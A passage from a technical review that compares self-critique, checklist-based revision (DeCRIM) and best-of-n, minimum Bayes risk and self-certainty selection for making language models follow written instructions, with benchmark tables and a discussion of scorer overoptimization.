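Most of Huang and colleagues' paper concerns reasoning, where the evidence against self-critique is stronger. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without outside information about which answers were right. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

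One of those questions is what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person. GPT-3.5 correctly chose a puncture wound. When then prompted to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that fencers normally use blunted swords and changed its answer to "competition".

A prompt that asks for problems implies that there are some, so the researchers tried other wordings. None improved the scores, though one that asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain the verdict lowered its mathematics score by only half a point. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the system never changed a correct answer.

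In Self-Refine's mathematics test, the model approved nearly everything, while here it often rejected good answers. Prompting can probably make a grader either too lenient or too harsh. A harsh grader does more damage in revision than in selection, because the good answers it rejects get rewritten.

Huang and colleagues also argued that any method using several calls should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of responses. They applied this to debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per mathematics problem, debate scored 83.0% and majority voting scored 88.2%. Majority voting doesn't work for a notice, since no two drafts will be identical, so the equivalent test for written instructions would compare refinement with selection among the same number of drafts.

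Their results may not fully apply to instruction following. The researchers accept that self-correction can work where a model can judge its output accurately, as with style or safety. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) treat the quality of the feedback as the main bottleneck and point out that a model can't supply knowledge it lacks by criticising itself. With written constraints, the knowledge is usually in the prompt. A model that has miscounted its words can still read the limit there, so checking again is more likely to help than it is on a problem the model can't solve.

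### Self-reflection on instruction-following tests

*When Thinking Fails* tests this directly, but it starts from a different problem. Asking models to reason step by step before answering lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14. The models tended to focus on the content and miss simple requirements such as a word limit, or to add a helpful explanation to an answer that was supposed to contain nothing else. In a small Qwen model, reasoning usually reduced attention to the constraints while the model wrote its answer, and the reduction was larger on average where reasoning had hurt the result.

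The researchers tried to fix this with self-reflection, in which the model keeps or revises its reasoned answer in a second call. This raised the scores of 11 of the 14 models on IFEval but lowered the scores of 10 on ComplexBench, a test of 1,150 instructions with constraints that depend on one another.

Both counts compare the revised answer with the one written with reasoning, which was usually worse than an answer written without it. The answer written without reasoning is a fairer baseline for deciding whether to pay for a second call.

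| Model and test | Plain answer | After reasoning | After self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, IFEval | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, IFEval | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, IFEval | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ComplexBench | 69.8% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ComplexBench | 71.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |

Self-reflection raised Llama-3-8B's score by 6 points but still left it 10 points below its plain answers. At least five other models also scored below their plain answers on IFEval. The stronger models in the table gained 1.5 and 3.1 points on IFEval, so a capable model can sometimes catch its own violations when the constraints are simple. On ComplexBench, even these models scored below their plain answers. ComplexBench's scoring may magnify the damage from a bad rewrite, because failing one constraint automatically fails any others that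 depend on it.

The paper doesn't compare self-reflection with drawing a second sample. Sampling two plain answers to an IFEval prompt and choosing between them would also need a grading call, but both answers would at least come from the better baseline.

### Accepting the first draft

Newer models still tend to approve their own drafts. In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran Self-Refine with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and let the feedback step determine when to stop. The model accepted its first draft for most questions. On three tests (expert-level academic questions, programming and graduate-level science), it averaged between 1.05 and 1.68 rounds per question, out of a maximum of eight. On the academic questions, a single answer was right only 48% of the time, so many of the accepted drafts were probably wrong.

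Qin and colleagues made a stricter version, in which they told the model to set its earlier reasoning aside, look for the weakest step and any unused information, and write at least three drafts before accepting one.

| Test | Single answer | Self-Refine | Stricter Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (100) | 48.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Programming (175) | 77.1% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Graduate science (198) | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
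| Visual puzzles (388) | 19.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% |

The stricter version did better on three of the four tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses in 2023. The differences are small: the five-point difference on the academic questions amounts to five questions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tougher review from that of the extra drafts.

Qin and colleagues also gave Sonnet eight independent answers at once and asked it to compare them and produce a final answer. This matched the stricter Self-Refine on the academic questions, at 58.0%, but scored only 77.2% on graduate science, 6 points below a single answer. So having more candidates didn't make up for the model's poor judgment of them. None of these tests involves written constraints, and the methods use different numbers of calls. Yang and colleagues' SELF-POT removes that difference by counting every call against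 a fixed budget.

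## DeCRIM: checking an answer against each instruction separately

DeCRIM ("decompose, critique and refine") applies self-refinement to prompts with several written constraints. It first turns the prompt into a checklist and gets a separate verdict on each item, whereas Self-Refine asks a model for general feedback on its draft. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested DeCRIM mainly on Mistral 7B, a small open model. An appendix compares DeCRIM with sampling fresh answers until one passes, which is close to self-critique and selection.

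Ferraz and colleagues open their paper with a request for a Twitter post that promotes AI with a holiday theme, makes fun of humanity in a funny and mean tone, and contains no hashtags. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral 7B all added hashtags, including "#NoTagNeeded" at the end of GPT-4-Turbo's post.

### The pipeline

For a version of this request that also sets a limit of 280 characters, the pipeline works as follows:

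1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A decomposer lists the constraints: fewer than 280 characters, no hashtags, a funny and mean tone about humanity, and a holiday theme when promoting AI.
3. A grader gives a verdict on each constraint. If the answer passes them all, the system returns it.
4. If the answer fails any, the model sees the prompt, its answer and a list of the violated constraints, and writes a corrected answer, which goes back to the grader.

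The loop runs for at most ten rounds. The same model can do all three jobs, or a different model can write the checklist or do the grading.

The grader explains each verdict before giving it, but the rewriting prompt omits the explanation and lists only the constraints that the answer broke. That is probably enough to fix a stray hashtag, but it helps less with a constraint such as tone, where the model also needs to know which words to change.

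### Real requests

Most tests of instruction following at the time used constraints researchers had invented, often so that a program could check them. Ferraz and colleagues built a test called RealInstruct from requests people had sent to AI assistants. They took the first message from each conversation in a public collection and removed requests that involved code or had no constraints. They estimate that 30% of real requests contain at least one constraint. The test set has 302 requests with 1,055 constraints, about 3.5 per request, compared with 1.4 in IFEval.

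Only 6.3% of these constraints belong to one of IFEval's 25 types. About a quarter, the largest named group, require the model to include something, such as advice on water safety. Others require it to communicate as Taylor Swift would or to use language suitable for a five-year-old. No program can check these, so GPT-4-Turbo scores the answers, one constraint at a time.

GPT-4 drafted the checklists, and the researchers had to correct or rewrite 42% of them. Some of the work was separating the constraints from the task and its background, which DeCRIM's decomposer doesn't have to do. Even so, writing a checklist for a real request is clearly harder than copying out the pottery studio's four constraints.

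### Results for Mistral 7B

The table shows instruction-level accuracy, the percentage of prompts for which the answer satisfies every constraint.

| Method | Checklist | Grader | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | None | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Prompt with a reminder | None | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Self-Refine | None | Mistral | 77.2 | 59.5 |
| DeCRIM | Mistral | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
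| DeCRIM | Mistral | Fine-tuned Mistral | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| DeCRIM | Ideal | Mistral | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| DeCRIM | Ideal | Fine-tuned Mistral | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| DeCRIM | Ideal | GPT-4 | Not tested | 68.2 |
| DeCRIM | Ideal | Ideal | 93.7 | 80.4 |

The reminder is one added sentence, "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints". The ideal checklist is the human-verified list that comes with each test. The ideal grader is a checking program on IFEval, and GPT-4-Turbo on RealInstruct.

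When Mistral wrote its own checklist and graded its own answers, it did no better than the reminder on IFEval and 1.6 points worse on RealInstruct. Self-Refine was also within a point of the reminder on both tests. Even these results overstate how well the methods that revise would work in practice, because the researchers report the best round for each setup, and a user wouldn't know in advance which round to stop at.

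The fine-tuned grader is a copy of Mistral trained on GPT-4-Turbo's explanations and verdicts for 2,500 constraints, at a cost of about $30. It raised the RealInstruct score to 80.5%, slightly above the 78.8% that GPT-4 scored with a single answer. On IFEval it gained only 0.7 points over the reminder, or about four prompts out of 541.

According to the paper's abstract, DeCRIM improves Mistral by 7.3% on RealInstruct and 8.0% on IFEval "even with weak feedback". These are relative gains over the reminder, equal to 5.6 and 4.8 percentage points. Both gains depend on the ideal checklist and the fine-tuned grader, so they don't show what Mistral can do alone.

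### Why Mistral could not grade itself

To test the graders, Ferraz and colleagues built EvalJudge, a set of 982 verdicts on answers to RealInstruct requests. Mistral wrote about half of the answers, and Vicuna 7B, another small open model, wrote the rest. Two groups of paid annotators labelled every constraint, and the researchers settled the final labels. The answers satisfied 81.4% of the constraints.

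A lenient grader would score misleadingly well on overall accuracy, so the F1 score on violated constraints is more useful. It combines the share of violations that a grader catches with the share of its rejections that are correct, and it is zero for a grader that passes everything.

| Grader | F1 on violations | Violations caught | Satisfied constraints rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21.9% | About 18% | About 11% |
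| Fine-tuned Mistral | 39.5% | About 37% | About 12% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 65.5% | About 63% | About 7% |

The paper doesn't give the last two columns, but they can be calculated from its F1 scores and the share of constraints satisfied. Mistral marked roughly four out of five violated constraints as satisfied. Fine-tuning doubled the number of violations it caught without making it reject many more good answers. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 score was close to that of the weaker group of human annotators, at 66.9%, so some of these constraints are hard for anyone to judge.

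These error rates explain why self-grading achieved so little. Suppose a prompt has three constraints, each bad answer breaks one of them, and the grader's errors are independent. Mistral would then reject about 30% of the fully compliant answers and only 36% of the bad ones. In a revision loop, it would rewrite good answers almost as often as bad ones. Ferraz and colleagues also attribute the poor results to weak feedback, which leads to unnecessary rewriting of good answers and leaves bad ones unchanged.

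The same Mistral grader would be nearly useless for selection. If 76.8% of candidates comply, as with the reminder on RealInstruct, about 78% of those it passes would comply. Picking among these could therefore raise compliance by only about 1.5 percentage points, however many candidates the system drew. The limit on compliance would rise to about 82% with the fine-tuned grader and about 89% with GPT-4-Turbo.

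All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and Mistral 7B was small even then. Current models follow instructions much better, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to them.

### Grading constraints one at a time or all together

Ferraz and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4-Turbo grades better when given one constraint per call. The costs below are for grading all of EvalJudge.

| Method | F1 on violations | Cost |
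|---|---|---|
| All constraints together, with explanations | 48.5% | $4.10 |
| One at a time, verdict only | 54.8% | $6.50 |
| One at a time, with explanations | 65.5% | $8.30 |

Grading each instruction separately, with explanations, was clearly best and cost about twice as much as grading them all together. Most of the extra cost came from input, because every call repeats the prompt and the answer. The grader wrote only slightly more text.

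The score for grading all constraints together may be unreliable. The paper also reports an average F1 of 72.0% for that method across violated and satisfied constraints, but no complete set of verdicts on EvalJudge could produce both figures. One may be a misprint, or the grader may have skipped some constraints. The advantage of adding explanations doesn't depend on either figure.

Newer graders seem to gain much less from separate calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared separate calls with grading everything together, using three fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of human-graded text. The two methods were equally accurate to within five points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and 7 were inconclusive. Grading everything together was clearly better in two and clearly worse in two. On the two sets with yes-or-no checklists,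 which covered chemistry answers and health advice, the methods were equally accurate in all six comparisons.

Grading each item separately took about five times as many calls as grading the whole checklist at once, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch think this is mainly because the grader writes a verdict and explanation for every item either way, and that output makes up most of the cost. They measured accuracy over all verdicts, which could hide a difference in how many violations the graders catch. Still, for a current model, grading the whole checklist in one call looks like a sensible default until a test on the user's own prompts shows otherwise.

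### How much to trust the ideal results

On RealInstruct, GPT-4-Turbo is both the ideal grader, which must approve an answer before the system stops rewriting it, and the model that scores the final answer. Any violation it misses both times raises the score, and ten rounds give it many chances to miss one. If it had only a 10% chance in each round of approving an answer that still breaks a constraint, it would approve 65% of such answers within ten rounds. The score of 93.7% is therefore too high by an unknown amount.

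Vicuna's results suggest that the effect could be large. With the ideal checklist and grader, its score rose from 57.6% to 91.7% on RealInstruct but only from 36.0% to 47.0% on IFEval, where a program graded the answers. It appeared to fix four-fifths of its failures on RealInstruct and about a sixth on IFEval. IFEval's constraints are harder for these models, which must explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

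Mistral's ideal score on IFEval, 80.4%, is better evidence. The same program checks the answers for revision and scores the final ones, but here its results define whether a constraint is satisfied. Once Mistral knew which constraints it had broken, it repaired about half of its failures, a far larger share than GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT did in Self-Refine's mathematics test. With written constraints, then, a weak model can often fix a violation that it would not have found on its own.

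Better grading also helped when it was far from ideal. GPT-4 was a mediocre judge of Mistral's IFEval answers, with an average F1 of 62.9%, but using it as the grader still raised Mistral's score by 8.1 points.

### Rewriting compared with fresh samples

The appendix describes a variant called generate-and-rank, which generates a new answer instead of rewriting the previous one. Despite its name, it draws candidates one at a time without ranking them, varying the prompt and the amount of randomness, and stops when one passes every constraint or when it has drawn ten.

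| Checklist and grader | Rewriting: RealInstruct | Fresh samples: RealInstruct | Rewriting: IFEval | Fresh samples: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral for both | 75.2 | 76.2 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Ideal checklist, Mistral as grader | 78.5 | 76.5 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
| Ideal for both | 93.7 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

With the ideal grader, sampling and rewriting performed about equally well. Because IFEval's program both picks and scores the candidates, the 81.7% is also the method's coverage with up to ten candidates. A single answer with the reminder complied 60.1% of the time, so choosing well could have added more than 21 points, but using Mistral to choose added none.

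Ferraz and colleagues conclude that rewriting works better than sampling when the grader is weak. Their evidence is the middle row, where rewriting leads by 2.0 and 2.8 points. When Mistral also wrote the checklist, sampling led by one point on RealInstruct and the two methods were almost level on IFEval. Each point on RealInstruct is only three requests, so these differences could easily be noise.

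Rewriting could still plausibly do better than drawing a new sample. If a grader wrongly rejects a compliant answer, a light rewrite may leave it compliant, whereas a new sample has to satisfy every constraint again. This advantage should be largest on prompts with many constraints, because a new answer has more chances to break one.

The comparison leaves out fresh samples with the fine-tuned grader, which is the most practical setup. It also reduces the checklist to a single pass or fail. Keeping all ten candidates and returning the one with the fewest violations could work better on prompts where no candidate passes every check, but the violation counts would be unreliable with Mistral as the grader.

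### Overall quality after rewriting

Rewriting an answer to satisfy more constraints can make it worse to read. To check for this, Ferraz and colleagues had Prometheus-2, an open model trained to judge text, compare each rewritten answer with the original. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its preference changed with the order.

When Mistral wrote the checklist and graded its own answers on RealInstruct, the judge preferred the rewrite 36.7% of the time and the original 22.4% of the time. On IFEval, the judge preferred the original more often, by 30.6% to 17.1%. With the ideal grader, compliance on IFEval rose by 20 points, but the judge still preferred the original more often, by 30.6% to 20.4%.

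The researchers blame repeated rewriting, since IFEval includes harder constraints and some that can't be met. They report that quality tends to improve when a revision succeeds. But in the self-graded test on RealInstruct, the judge preferred the rewrites even though compliance fell, so overall preference is a poor substitute for checking the constraints.

Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, also attributes the loss of quality to excessive revision. Regenerating a whole answer often dropped correct parts, so Park had the model edit only the parts that failed. The system checks for repetition and poor structure before it grades the constraints. For length limits, a program counts the characters and the model only decides whether the count is within range. That would have prevented the grader's mistake about the pottery studio's 65-word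 notice.

Park reports that the revised answers won 64% of comparisons with the originals. The method uses a stronger model to extract the constraints, so the improvement doesn't come from careful editing alone. Selection avoids accumulated edits.

### What the extra rounds cost

Ferraz and colleagues argue that DeCRIM uses less computation than methods that always write several candidates, because it rewrites only when the grader finds a violation. The grader found one for about 25% of prompts, and most revisions came in the first round. Best-of-n with a fixed pool generates every candidate, even when the first was fine.

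The saving is smaller than that figure suggests. Every prompt still needs a checklist and at least one round of grading, and prompts whose answers keep failing can use all ten rounds. On RealInstruct, self-graded DeCRIM took 11.2 hours of generation and scored lower than the prompt with a reminder, which took 2.5 hours. Mistral could have written more than four answers to every request in the time DeCRIM took. The fine-tuned grader cut the time to 6.9 hours, partly because its better verdicts caused fewer unnecessary rewrites.

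The saving also comes from stopping early, which sampling can do too. Generate-and-rank already draws a second candidate only when the first one fails.

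## Best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk: choosing without a written critique

DeCRIM's sampling variant needs a grader to mark each constraint as pass or fail. Other methods choose from a pool of candidates without a list of constraints. They give each candidate one overall score, pick the one that agrees best with the rest, or measure the model's confidence as it wrote each one. These methods start from the same drafts, so a checklist is worth writing only if it leads to better choices than they do.

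### Using the other candidates as reference answers

In the simplest version of best-of-n, a language-model judge reads the prompt and one candidate and gives a score. These judges are more accurate when they can also see a good answer written by a person, but someone who already had one wouldn't need the model. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the other candidates as reference answers instead. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes it as choosing the output with the lowest expected error rather than the highest probability.

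With n candidates, the score of candidate yᵢ is:

score(yᵢ) = (1/n) × [u(yᵢ, y₁) + u(yᵢ, y₂) + … + u(yᵢ, yₙ)]

Here u(yᵢ, yⱼ) is the judge's rating of yᵢ when yⱼ is the reference answer. The system returns the candidate with the highest average rating. Because the references are samples from the model, this average estimates how highly the judge would rate a candidate against the model's typical answer.

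Take the studio's three notices. A is too long but gives the refund date, B satisfies every constraint, and C is short but has no date. Suppose the judge gives these ratings out of five, leaving out each notice's comparison with itself:

| Candidate | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | – | 2.5 |

B wins because it shares the refund date with A and the brevity with C. Nobody told the judge to look for either.

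This takes six calls to the judge, or nine with the self-comparisons, while ordinary best-of-3 takes three. In general, the method needs about n² calls instead of n, so 30 candidates need about 900 calls instead of 30.

Majority voting, the usual method for mathematics problems, is a special case of minimum Bayes risk selection. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) proves that if the rating is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't, the candidate with the highest average rating is the one with the most common answer. A judge's rating extends the idea to notices and letters, where no two drafts match exactly.

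### Results on general requests

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested the method on five of Meta's Llama models. Each model wrote 30 candidates per prompt. The judge was Prometheus-2-7B, the smaller version of the open judging model that Ferraz and colleagues used to compare rewrites. It writes an explanation and then a score from 1 to 5, but only the score affects the choice. The judge can also score an answer without a reference, so they could compare minimum Bayes risk directly with best-of-30.

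OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the final answers on two sets of requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and reports how often an answer beats one from GPT-4, adjusted for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10. The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer, always choosing the most likely next token.

| Model | AlpacaEval: greedy | Best-of-30 | Minimum Bayes risk | MT-Bench: greedy | Best-of-30 | Minimum Bayes risk |
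|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.4% | 16.4% | 17.7% | 5.72 | 5.77 | 6.10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 19.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 5.90 | 6.08 | 6.26 |
| Llama-2-70B | 22.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 6.50 | 6.65 | 6.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.4% | 35.5% | 37.9% | 7.54 | 7.66 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 42.7% | 44.3% | 46.0% | 8.29 | 8.42 | 8.50 |

Minimum Bayes risk gained 3.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.28 on MT-Bench, about twice the gains from best-of-30 (1.7 and 0.13). It also did better on average with each of the five other judges the researchers tried on MT-Bench.

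Two of those judges, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, graded their own candidates. Best-of-30, which scores each candidate separately, raised the 8B model's MT-Bench score only from 7.54 to 7.60. Minimum Bayes risk, which compares the candidates with each other, raised it to 7.80. The 70B model's score rose from 8.29 to 8.35 with best-of-30 and to 8.52 with minimum Bayes risk.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. A reference answer may make each rating more accurate, or averaging 30 ratings may smooth out the judge's mistakes on individual ratings. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because best-of-30 had only one rating per candidate. A fairer comparison would have rated each candidate 30 times without a reference and averaged the results. Drawing more candidates wouldn't have made up the difference, since on Llama-2-70B both methods levelled off at around 20 candidates.

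Agreement between candidates is useful even without a judge. Minimum Bayes risk still gained 1.3 points on AlpacaEval when ROUGE, a count of shared words, replaced the judge's rating. That was not far below best-of-30 with the judge. ROUGE doesn't use the prompt, so it can only have helped by avoiding unusual drafts. Returning the longest candidate lowered the score by 3.5 points.

A better scorer can also make the extra comparisons unnecessary. Best-of-30 with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model (a model trained on preferences to give answers a numerical score), gained 0.34 on MT-Bench. This was slightly more than minimum Bayes risk gained with Prometheus, and it took a thirtieth of the scoring calls. One likely reason is that Starling's scores are continuous, while Prometheus uses whole numbers from 1 to 5 and so gives many candidates the same score.

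The researchers also checked some results by having four volunteers compare Llama-2-70B's answers to 60 prompts. Minimum Bayes risk beat greedy decoding 18 times and lost 10, with 32 draws. Best-of-30 won 13 and lost 11. These results agree in direction with GPT-4o's scores, but the samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

"Instruction-following" in the paper's title means answering general requests well. For every prompt, Prometheus used the same rubric covering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and detail. Neither test counts violated constraints, and the chosen answers were slightly longer on average than greedy ones, so a method that wins on AlpacaEval could still do badly on prompts with a 60-word limit.

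### Training on the chosen answers

To avoid generating 30 drafts and 900 ratings for every request, Wu and colleagues trained models on the method's choices. They first gave two Llama-2 base models ordinary training in answering requests. Each model then wrote 12 candidates for each of 3,000 new prompts, and they paired each prompt's highest-scoring candidate with its lowest. They trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, and repeated the process twice with new prompts.

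| Method | AlpacaEval: 7B | 13B | MT-Bench, first turn: 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, single answer | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Before training, minimum Bayes risk with 30 candidates | 10.0% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| After training on best-of-12 choices, single answer | 6.4% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| After training on minimum Bayes risk choices, single answer | 8.9% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

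In three of the four comparisons, a single answer from the trained model beat the untrained model's pick from 30. The answers grew longer with each round of training. Training therefore removes the extra computation that selection requires at the time of use, but it also builds the judge's preferences into the model, including any preference for more detail than a user's length limit allows.

### Asking for the most consistent answer

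Universal self-consistency uses a single extra call to select an answer by a similar kind of agreement. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the candidates into one prompt and ask the model that wrote them to pick the most consistent one. The model replies with that candidate's number, so the call produces little text, but each added candidate makes the prompt longer.

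Google's PaLM 2-L reached 90.2% on grade-school mathematics with eight candidates, almost the same as the 90.4% from counting votes. The method was much less effective on open-ended questions. The table compares its results with a random candidate and with the best candidate in each pool of eight.

| Task and measure | Random candidate | Most consistent | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, correct answers | 82.9% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
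| Open-ended questions, truthful answers | 62.9% | 67.7% | 93.8% |
| Report summaries, word overlap with an expert's summary | 38.5 | 40.2 | 46.1 |

The method captured more than half of the possible improvement over a random choice on mathematics, but about a sixth on open-ended questions. The pool often contained a truthful answer, but the most typical answer frequently wasn't truthful.

For the summaries, Chen and colleagues also changed one word in the selection prompt to ask for the most detailed candidate instead of the most consistent. The score rose from 40.2 to 42.4, more than doubling the gain over a random candidate. A criterion suited to the task worked better than consensus, which gives some reason to think checklists could help, although a word-overlap score probably rewards detail.

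Adding more candidates doesn't always help. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16, perhaps because the prompt became too long or the model miscounted. The order of the candidates made little difference.

Wu and colleagues compared universal self-consistency with minimum Bayes risk, using newer Llama-3.1 models that could fit 30 candidates in one prompt. On AlpacaEval, the 8B model scored 34.2% with greedy decoding, 37.3% with universal self-consistency and 40.2% with minimum Bayes risk. The 70B model scored 42.1%, 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Universal self-consistency therefore achieved about half of the improvement with one selection call, while minimum Bayes risk used 900, though the two methods used different judges.

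### Measuring the model's confidence

Self-certainty needs no selection call at all. While writing a candidate, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score the candidate by how far those probabilities are from an even spread. For a candidate of m tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is:

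self-certainty = −(1/(mV)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a score of zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The score is high when the model assigns very low probabilities to nearly all the alternatives.

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with more familiar measures, such as the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Most of the other measures favoured longer answers, but length had little effect on self-certainty. On a set of recent mathematics problems, self-certainty was also the only measure whose results kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64.

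With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, choosing by self-certainty scored 54.6% with 8 candidates and 56.7% with 64, compared with 49.1% for taking the first usable answer. Majority voting scored higher, with 58.6% for 8 candidates and 63.4% for 64. Kang and colleagues got slightly higher scores than that by giving more confident candidates more votes, but their method requires answers that match.

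In code generation, where many different programs can solve the same problem, self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. It also beat universal self-consistency, which did worse than greedy decoding on the Llama model. Code generation is still very different from writing a notice with a required tone and word limit.

A model can be confident about every token of a notice that is five words too long, because the formula doesn't include the word limit. The method also needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. These probabilities are easy to get from a model running on the user's own computers, but not from a service that returns only text or the few most likely tokens.

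### When choosing harder makes the answer worse

All these methods replace the quality a user wants with something easier to measure. If the measure sometimes gives the top score to a bad answer, a larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer, and the system will pick it.

Suppose 1% of drafts violate a constraint but always get the highest score, for example because a warm, elaborate style obscures a missing refund date. The scorer ranks the other 99% perfectly, and 60% of those comply.

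| Candidates | A misleading draft is in the pool | The returned answer complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 93.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 52.6% |

With 64 candidates, the system does worse than if it had returned its first draft. The accept-or-reject grader described earlier levelled off with more candidates but never got worse, because the system picked at random among those that passed. A checklist score gives similar protection if the system breaks ties at random. If the misleading drafts here got four out of four along with every compliant draft, they would make up only 1.7% of the top group, however large the pool. Breaking ties with a finer score would remove this protection if the misleading drafts scored highest on it.

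A standard formula limits how far best-of-n can move a model's answers from what it would normally write. If no two answers tie, the system returns an answer that outscores a share q of the model's other answers n × qⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the model would write it in a single draft. This is because all n − 1 rivals must score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the returned answers gives:

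distance from the base model = log n − (n − 1)/n

This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For n = 4 it is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, and for n = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. Ties can only reduce the divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound.

The bound grows slowly, which is one reason best-of-n is fairly safe with small pools. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, so in the example above, best-of-4 can return a misleading draft at most 4% of the time. But the bound is the same for a perfect scorer and a useless one, so it doesn't show whether selection improves the answers.

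*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection for those scores became stronger, the large model's score typically rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the paper fitted the improvement in the large model's score with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the distance above and α and β depend on the scorer. This peaks at d = α/(2β), so a less reliable scorer calls for a smaller pool.

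In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can be optimal with a well-chosen n if the base model produces good answers often enough, but that too large an n can lower quality. They also designed a selection method, based on caution about high scores, whose guarantee doesn't worsen as samples are added.

Kang and colleagues tested a rule that is easy to avoid but shows how much a noisy score can reduce accuracy when an answer needs no support from other candidates. The rule averaged the self-certainty of all the candidates that gave the same final answer, then chose the answer with the highest average. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 candidates to 32.9% with 64, while majority voting improved. A rare wrong answer needs only one overconfident candidate to get a high average, and a larger pool contains more rare answers.

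### Whether models choose better than they write

A model can select well among its own answers only if it can recognise the better ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* with 14 models and four tasks: grade-school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them all in one prompt and chose the best. The researchers subtracted the average score of a randomly chosen answer from the average score of the model's choice, so a positive difference means that choosing helped.

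| Task | Average difference | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | −0.76 points | −5.9 to +2.2 |
| Trivia | −0.99 points | −16.9 to +3.2 |
| Misconceptions | +0.06 points | −4.7 to +2.1 |
| MT-Bench (scored out of 10) | −0.06 | −0.51 to +0.19 |

Only two of the 55 results were clear improvements, both on trivia. The trivia average would be slightly positive without the untuned Llama-2-7B, which lost 16.9 points. Stronger models generally did better. On MT-Bench, all four Llama-3 models and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained a little from choosing, while the other eight models lost.

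Giving Llama-2 chat models more worked examples, or examples with explanations, also produced no reliable gain. Scoring each answer separately instead of choosing from a list made little difference.

These results give us reason not to assume that judging is easier than writing, but the measure has several weaknesses. One is that it doesn't account for how much better the model could have done. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, even a perfect judge can't beat a random choice. If random answers are right 75% of the time and the pool contains a right answer 80% of the time, a gain of one point is a fifth of what was possible. GPT-4-Turbo started at 93.6% on the mathematics problems, so it could gain at most 6.4 points.

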